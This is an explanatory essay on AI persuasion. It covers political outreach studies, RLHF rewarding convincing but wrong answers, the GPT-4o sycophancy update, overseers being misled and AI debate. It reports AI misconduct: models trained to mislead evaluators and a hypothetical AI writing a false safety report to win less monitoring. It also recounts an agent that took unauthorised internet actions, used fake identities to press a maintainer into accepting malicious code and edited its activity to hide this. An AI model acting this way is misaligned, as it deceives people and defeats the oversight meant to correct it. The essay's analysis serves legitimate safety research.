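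People may also hold it against a campaign that it used a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them. In some versions a human campaigner tried to change their mind, and in others a chatbot did. The paper describes one penalty for trying to persuade and another for using AI. Imagined reactions can differ from real ones, but a penalty of this kind would offset some of what a campaign gains from each conversation.

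### Persuasion inside an ordinary chatbot

Reach would matter much less if people were already talking to the persuader, and many voters do consult chatbots about politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could try to influence these people without buying ads.

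Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used the unmodified version, but had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

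Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation.

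His experiment is the best evidence so far on AI persuasion in daily use, but the small effect has at least two explanations. People may have resisted or ignored the chatbot's arguments, or the subject may have come up too rarely for them to hear many. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a chatbot's owner could program it to raise the subject itself. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, and voters may be easier to influence on a local candidate they know nothing about.

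A one-percentage-point change across all users of a popular chatbot could decide a close election. But in an experiment with about a thousand people per group, chance could easily produce an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations.

Commercial chatbots may also influence voters without anyone intending it. In the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used the memory.

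With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by an extra 0.10 standard deviations, a tiny change, and the researchers call their results preliminary. If the change affected users at all, it would mostly have strengthened their existing beliefs rather than converted them. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

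### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, its effect should have been visible in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads but said the ads weren't very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If those ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

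A few campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Tadepalli attributes the gap to the people and situations that researchers study. Participants volunteer to read long, dense messages, which he thinks suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. They also trust the AI by default. A canvasser at the door or a stranger on the internet has none of these advantages.

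The evidence about ads is the weakest part of his case. AI-generated ads can be cheaper to make than ads with actors and a film crew, but they can't answer a viewer's objections, and the experiments in which AI beat skilled humans were all conversations. The election result also adds little support, because an unpopular party can lose badly even if its ads work, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them.

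The text messages are better evidence, and they support Simon's point about attention. Still, a response rate of 1.7% isn't negligible for a system that can answer everyone at once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that volunteers use some of the same services for two-way conversations. If a campaign texted 10 million voters and 1.7% replied, one chatbot could conduct the resulting 170,000 conversations, which would otherwise require a large number of volunteers.

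### Would anyone notice?

If the chatbot in those text exchanges was as persuasive as the ones in Canada and Poland, one in ten people who replied switched their vote. With a response rate of 1.7%, that would be 0.17% of the voters it contacted. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the gap between the parties among those voters would change by 0.34 points. Nobody could detect a change that small in election results when the polls were wrong by four points.

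Even a randomised experiment could miss an effect of 0.17 percentage points. If a campaign sent chatbot messages to a randomly chosen half of its list and then surveyed both halves, it would need well over a million people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. Nearly everyone who was sent the messages would have ignored them, and including their answers would dilute the effect on the few who replied.

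The campaign could do this much more cheaply by sending the second half of the voters messages from a chatbot that talks about something unrelated, such as local parks, and comparing only the people who reply in each half. About 400 replies per group would be enough to detect a switch by one person in ten, as long as the two opening messages were similar enough to attract the same kind of people. At a response rate of 1.7%, the campaign would need to text fewer than 25,000 voters per group.

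The midterms are good evidence against a large effect on elections, since even a very persuasive chatbot can't do much if 98% of people don't answer it, but they are poor evidence about how persuasive it is to people who do answer. Tadepalli's subtitle, that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen, is roughly consistent with both points.

Covert influence is even harder to assess. Tadepalli points out that in OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying. But OpenAI can only report the operations it finds, and it is less likely to find one that looks like ordinary people talking. The report also dates from 2024, when the models were weaker.

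In a secret experiment that gave a very different result, researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same forum. The Reddit accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

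The experiment was unethical, but Linch thinks this made it more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. It shows that AI can persuade people who haven't signed up for a study and don't know they are talking to an AI. But the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can get the attention of people who would rather be left alone.

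Linch nevertheless rates AI's persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, lower than the experiments alone would suggest. His definition of persuasion includes building relationships, holding attention and inventing ideologies, as well as changing an opinion in a chat. His estimate is reasonable under that broad definition, but it relies on a lack of visible effects, which might partly be because people haven't looked for them.

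### Strategy and mediation

Persuasion is also only one part of politics. Politicians have to choose allies, predict what rivals will do and write agreements that opposing groups can accept. Two AI systems built for such tasks succeeded without relying mainly on persuasion.

The first was Cicero, which Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Before each turn the players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at the same time. Nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. Cicero used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, and chose moves that did well against those predictions. It then used a language model to write messages that fitted its plan.

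In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wongkamjan and colleagues, suggests that Cicero won mainly through strategy rather than by talking people into alliances. The team ran about two dozen further games and compared what players said with what they then did. Cicero consistently outplayed humans but was less able to persuade or deceive them.

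An AI system could become politically useful in the same way. A party that knew which districts to contest, or which coalition partner was bluffing, might gain more than a party with a better chatbot. Experiments that measure changes in opinion would not detect that kind of influence. However, Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, so Cicero could practise in a way that no political adviser can.

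The second system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, is designed to find positions that a divided group can support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

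Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The human mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't mean that the machine would beat an experienced diplomat. The machine selected statements by predicting who would endorse them, and one way to get everyone's endorsement is to say little that anyone could object to. Letting members criticise the draft gives some protection, because they can complain that it left out what mattered to them.

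AI can also help in a more modest way, by improving political conversations without arguing for either side. The Decoder describes an experiment in which 1,574 people with different views on gun control chatted online while GPT-3 suggested politer wording for their messages before they sent them. They accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, and the quality of the discussions improved.

### Why voters struggle to judge political advice

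A voter who takes an AI's advice will rarely find out whether it was good. Suppose a chatbot tells her to support a candidate who promises to bring down rents by allowing more building. If the candidate wins, the new homes will take years to appear, and she will probably vote again before then. By the time they are built, rents will also have responded to interest rates, wages and how many people moved to the city. If rents have risen, they might have risen even more without the new homes.

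The quiz takers who argued with Claude could sometimes catch it defending an answer they knew was wrong, and they trusted it less afterwards. Voters get few chances to catch an AI this way. They also choose between candidates rather than individual policies, so they can learn little from a bad result on rents about whether they should have voted for the other candidate, who would have done many other things differently.

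Some of the advice also concerns values, such as whether lower rents would be worth losing some woodland. An adviser can influence that choice by talking mostly about rents or mostly about trees. The Princeton researchers found this kind of slant in ChatGPT's answers.

Voters have some protection, since rival parties and journalists point out what a politician has left out. But rivals and journalists find it much harder to answer a private chatbot conversation than a public speech, because they don't know what the chatbot told the voter.

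### How developers and regulators treat the risk

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Two months later OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing its models for severe dangers before release. Persuasion was one of the four risks it promised to track, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously.

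OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion in 2024. Chen and colleagues criticise that rating because it relied mainly on people's opinions of how persuasive a text was rather than on whether the text changed anyone's mind. They cite research in which the two measures were rarely correlated, so the rating could have been far too high or far too low.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. The framework covers severe harms, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would handle political manipulation through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them, and by investigating misuse such as influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

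There is a case for governing persuasion through usage rules instead of a threshold for release. The damage from persuasion is gradual and hard to measure, and a test that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one isn't much use as a condition for release. The argument against it is that usage rules depend on noticing misuse, and a company can change them more quietly than it can ignore a public threshold.

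Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably cause severe harm on a large scale. The company must therefore judge a model's effect on the world as well as its skill in a test, and the midterms show how difficult that is.

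The European Union also treats manipulation as a major risk. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it committed to assess a risk that it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

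The code pays particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people aren't aware of or can't reasonably detect. Kalla's results support the first concern more than the second, since the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. Regulators still have a reason to worry about hidden persuasion, because people who don't know about it can't refuse it as they could an open conversation.

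A threshold for what a model can do also doesn't determine what it will agree to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people of harmful things, such as joining extremist movements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, although Google DeepMind was the company that had added a threshold for manipulation. Such refusals would do little to protect elections anyway, because arguing for a mainstream candidate isn't extreme.

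## Why does training on human approval go wrong?

Training on human approval goes wrong when people approve of answers for reasons other than correctness. The training then rewards a model for sounding convincing, even if nobody meant it to persuade anyone. A model that refuses every request for propaganda can still learn to make its mistakes look correct.

### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The resulting model isn't yet a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which at this stage continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with what looks like a news item about President Bush signing an executive order. Further training teaches such a model to answer questions, and *reinforcement learning from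 human feedback* (RLHF) is a large part of that training.

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting human feedback, training a reward model and optimising the language model. Usually, raters read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores typically have to fit the formula

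probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

This is Elo's formula on a different scale. If A scores 2.2 higher than B, about nine raters in ten should prefer A. Finally, the language model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Using a reward model saves money. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 rounds of practice, and paying people to judge every round of a modern model's training would cost far more. RLHF has also been very useful. It increased raters' preference for InstructGPT's answers as much as making a model more than 100 times bigger did, although this gain is itself a measure of human approval.

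A developer who wants correct answers therefore uses raters' choices as a substitute for the truth, and the reward model's scores as a substitute for the raters' choices. Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two summaries of a drug trial. One accurately calls the result uncertain, and the other calls it a clear success. If the rater prefers the second, the reward model learns to score confident summaries more highly, and the language model learns to write them. The language model receives the same reward whether the rater approved an answer because it was right or because it was misleading.

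### The arithmetic of approval

A small mathematical model shows how much this matters. Let Q be an answer's real quality and P its persuasiveness, meaning everything else about it that wins approval. The rater's approval is

S = Q + P

Assume that Q and P vary independently from one answer to the next and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_P. Then S is also normal, with standard deviation σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_P²).

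Now let a system write 100 answers and keep the one with the highest S. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so S rises by 2.51σ_S. Quality and persuasiveness contribute to that rise in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations):

rise in Q = 2.51 × σ_Q² / σ_S

rise in P = 2.51 × σ_P² / σ_S

If Q and P both have a standard deviation of 1, σ_S is about 1.41, and Q and P each rise by 1.77. If P's standard deviation is 3 instead, σ_S is about 3.16, and Q rises by only 0.79 while P rises by 7.14. A perfect judge, who responded only to quality, would have raised Q by 2.51 in either case.

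In the model, a weaker judge has a larger σ_P. A cardiologist who reads 100 answers about heart drugs mostly notices which are correct, so persuasiveness makes little difference to the ranking, while someone with no medical training mostly notices which are clear and confident. Harder questions make the cardiologist a weaker judge too, because less of the answers' quality is visible. In the second example, the developer would see approval rise by 7.93, and nine-tenths of that rise would come from persuasiveness.

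Quality still improves in both examples. More selection would even improve it further: the best of 10,000 answers would have a Q about 1.22 above average, though its P would be about 11 above. This reassuring result depends on the assumption that Q and P are independent. If their correlation is ρ, then

rise in Q = 2.51 × (σ_Q² + ρσ_Qσ_P) / σ_S, where σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_P² + 2ρσ_Qσ_P)

| σ_P (σ_Q is always 1) | Correlation ρ | Change in Q | Change in P |
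|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.79 | +7.14 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.74 | +7.30 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.47 | +7.11 |

If the correlation is negative enough (below −σ_Q/σ_P, or −1/3 here), choosing the most approved answer lowers quality. The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. People who understand a subject tend to explain it better, which makes it positive. But when a question has no clear answer, a careful reply needs many qualifications while an invented one can be neat, which can make it negative. Training may also weaken an initially positive correlation, since a model can learn to sound like an expert without learning what the expert knows.

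The other assumptions are also optimistic. If extremely persuasive answers are much more common than a bell curve predicts, the top answer out of a very large number will get its score almost entirely from P, and its quality may barely exceed the average. RLHF also changes the model rather than choosing from a fixed set of answers, so the model can end up writing things it would almost never have written before.

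### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether this training misleads real people. It compares models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

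The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different AI models, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest.

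| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). After training with the task-specific one, evaluators were wrong more often than a coin toss would be. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions.

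Laziness doesn't explain the errors either. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking programs the model wrote after RLHF. RLHF did change the answers. The reading model made up evidence both before and after, but before RLHF that evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and some included convincing statistics.

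After RLHF, the model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers look for first. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator devised but only 26.8% of the full set, while the one written before RLHF passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward is the most likely cause.

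### How ordinary was the training?

Wen and colleagues said they used a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During training, the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens (word fragments), roughly a tenth of the average length. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never received any of the passage, so they could only score an argument on whether it sounded good.

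Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward went up. So the original result also depended on something about the older model or the way it answered. They found less severe truncation in the programming task, where about a third of problem descriptions were incomplete.

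*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They say that many companies have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point has some merit, since raters do approve things they haven't checked. But a rater with three minutes to read a passage is still better placed than a reward model that never sees it, and a developer who noticed that most of the training questions were unanswerable would fix them.

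Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their work doesn't overturn the finding that the trained models' wrong answers fooled people more often, even though those people had the whole passage. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such models. In terms of the S = Q + P model, the reward reflected almost no differences in quality when passages were cut, so training could raise only P. With full passages, models could score well more easily by being right. Developers can restore a missing passage, but they have no such fix when a task is too hard for anyone to check, which is the situation scalable oversight has to deal with.

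Other research suggests the effect extends beyond broken software. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one of the paper's tests, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression.

### The GPT-4o update

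A real-world example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

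For the update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Earlier research by Sharma and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful.

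Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

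OpenAI relied partly on its users' judgments in both training and the final test, so the test was prone to miss the same problems as the training. A second group of judges helps much less if it has the same weaknesses as the first.

The case is not a clean experiment, though, because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of what each contributed. Chandna and colleagues also point out that ratings from users differ from those of paid raters, who follow instructions and have no personal stake in the answer. The flattery was so crude that people noticed it within days. Wrong answers like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment are harder to notice, because a developer who reads a sample of them may be fooled too.

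### Is judging easier than producing?

The main reason for optimism is that people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation". Spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning. Buyers compare phones they couldn't build, and most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

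Leike's most relevant example is scientific peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend perhaps 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree because the same polished writing impressed both of them.

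John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that checking work is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he treats this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. If checking is easy, people can safely delegate work to AI and reject whatever is bad, but otherwise they will accept work with flaws they never thought to look for. Wentworth thinks this already happens with household goods, whose buyers often overlook flaws such as poor ergonomics.

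Some things are harder to check than to make. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Security is a more practical example. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check whether the site works. Nobody can check as quickly that it has no security holes, because a reviewer has to examine the whole program to rule out even one well-hidden hole, which would be enough to compromise it.

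Optimists reply that a supervisor can reject work that is too complicated to check, which is a good rule but works only when people know they haven't understood something. For example, a contractor who delivers tangled code can be asked to rewrite it more clearly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to call each program correct or incorrect, and might have done better if they could have sent back unreadable ones. But the rule wouldn't have helped with the reading task, where wrong arguments seemed perfectly clear.

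Another reply is that a flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people miss many bugs in a large program but can judge much more easily whether a bug is real once another AI has pointed it out. If so, a supervisor with good helpers only has to follow a criticism, not come up with it. This is easier, but the supervisor may still reject a valid criticism, as a jury can when a lawyer points out a real flaw in an opponent's argument.

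Leike is right about most work that people do for each other, but training on approval changes which work the judge sees. A model that learns from thousands of verdicts will make fewer of the mistakes that judges catch and keep making the ones they miss. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment changed in this way. Leike himself concedes that inputs designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge, and that models will at some point learn to fool human evaluators. Judging has to be easy for the answers that survive training, and no one can show that it is by looking at average answers.

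### Overseers who can be talked round

The stakes are much higher when AI systems do work that determines how much freedom AI gets. Leike's plan was for AI to do most of the research on making AI safe while humans checked the results. He acknowledged that this research would need especially close scrutiny because it would influence how developers build the next generation of AI, which could give AI systems a route to power over people.

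Suppose an AI system gives excellent answers to everything its overseers can check. After some months, they trust it more than they trust most of their colleagues. It then assesses its successor and writes a persuasive but wrong report, which concludes that the successor can safely run with less monitoring and more access to the company's computers. Once the overseers approve this, the successor takes over more of the research, including the tests that might have exposed the mistake. With each further decision, people depend more on information from the systems they are supposed to oversee.

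Reviewers under pressure to release a product may prefer reassuring reports, and a model trained on their approval could learn to write them without having any secret plan. Training a model to convince people is also much cheaper than training it to be right, because any rater can say whether an explanation was convincing, while judging whether it was correct takes an expert who has done the work.

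Companies can require several people to approve an important decision. If three reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of bad proposals and make their mistakes independently, all three will approve only one bad proposal in a thousand. But if the same misleading argument works on all of them, they could approve close to one in ten. Repeated attempts also make a wrong approval more likely. A reviewer who wrongly approves 2% of bad proposals has an 87% chance of approving at least one in 100 independent attempts. In practice, a reviewer who catches one trick becomes more suspicious of the next, which lowers that chance, but only if the reviewer knows the attempts come from the same source.

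This scenario is still speculative. The experiments in which AI was more persuasive than people measured strangers' opinions after short chats. A team of specialists deciding whether to release a model has more knowledge and more time, and can run its own tests.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade a real reviewer to approve something harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a simulated hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

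In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

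AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Some runs also contained a mistake that made the challenge seem impossible to solve in the intended way. AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in pursuing its task, and its report doesn't link the behaviour to training on human approval. The case therefore supports only the part of the worry about persuasion and oversight that an agent can resort to deceiving a reviewer without being told to.

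The maintainer was also in a stronger position than many overseers would be. The proposal came from strangers with no record of good work to inspire trust, and the maintainer could read both the code and the arguments for it. Refusing had almost no downside. A reviewer at an AI company who rejects a safety assessment may delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and may have to explain what is wrong with an argument that everyone else found convincing.

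## Can a human judge find the truth by hearing two AIs argue?

Hearing two AIs argue helps human judges find the truth, but much less than the inventors of AI debate hoped. Judges have done best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges hadn't read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without such a text, in which 41.3% of judges chose the right answer before a debate and 57.6% afterwards.

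### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who overlooks a mistake has no opposing system to point it out.

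The two systems would train by self-play, as AI systems did for Go and Dota 2. A beginner can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, is good, but can ask another copy of the program for its best reply, then for the best reply to that, and so on, and count the score when the game ends. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. But the comparison leaves out the riskiest part of debate, because arguments can mislead a human judge into a wrong verdict, while the rules of Go always score the game correctly.

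When two copies of one model debate, they are equally skilled, so a dishonest debater has no advantage in skill over an honest one. Neither copy has to lie, and both may give the same answer. If honesty is the best way to win, training should make both copies honest. Developers would need debates only during training, and afterwards the model could answer questions without them. Most experiments still make one debater defend a wrong answer, to test whether the honest side would win.

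### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

Debaters can narrow a long dispute to a point that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a smaller version of their example, the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000. The right answer is 168, but one debater, Alice, says 169. The judge knows basic arithmetic but doesn't have time to test a thousand numbers.

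Alice has to split her total into a count for each half of the range. She claims 95 primes up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000. The other debater, Bob, knows that the second figure should be 73, so he challenges it. Alice now has to split that range, and she claims 38 primes from 501 to 750 and 36 above that. Bob challenges the 38. After about ten such steps, the disputed range contains a single number, 561, which Alice has to call prime. Bob points out that 561 is 3 times 187. The judge checks that multiplication, confirms that Alice's figures added up at every step, and declares Bob the winner.

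If Alice had hidden the extra prime somewhere else, Bob would have narrowed the debate to that place instead. For a count up to a billion, the debate would need about 30 steps, because each step halves the range. The judge's work therefore grows very slowly as the question gets harder.

Everyday questions can work in a similar way, though less neatly. In another example from the paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. Alice and Bob are each supposed to pick the argument most likely to win, so they don't discuss beaches, prices or the weather. If both choose well, the outcome of this argument is evidence about how the others would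 have gone.

### What the theory proves

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They support this assumption with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them.

For the proof, a computer program H replaces the human judge. H runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Working alone, H can answer only questions that it can solve directly. If an AI system may offer it evidence x, H can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who may reply y, a claim about question q wins if

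∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means that some statement x makes H accept the claim whatever the opponent replies. A longer debate adds more statements and replies to the formula. The paper shows that if both debaters play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can decide any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE contains problems far beyond what a program like H could solve alone.

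In a first small test, the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The program recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but favoured the true digit 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the lying debater did not have to commit to one false digit in advance.

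### Why the human case stays open

The proof assumes debaters that always find the best argument and a judge that never errs at the final step. Human judges make mistakes, and skilled debaters may steer an argument towards those mistakes. The theory also works best for questions that break into separate steps, such as counting primes. But a doctor may base a diagnosis on ten weak signs, and a judge would learn little from seeing any one of them confirmed or refuted.

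Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that only experiments with people can show whether human judges are good enough. They suggest that debate may amplify differences in judging ability. Judges who are willing to give up a prejudice when someone points it out could become more accurate, while those who enjoy having it confirmed could become less accurate. If this is right, debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and does harm below it. They acknowledge that the threshold is only an intuition and could differ from question to question.

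A judge can side with a liar simply by misunderstanding the question. This happened in one of their own informal trials, where two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next trial, they let a judge ask questions during the debate.

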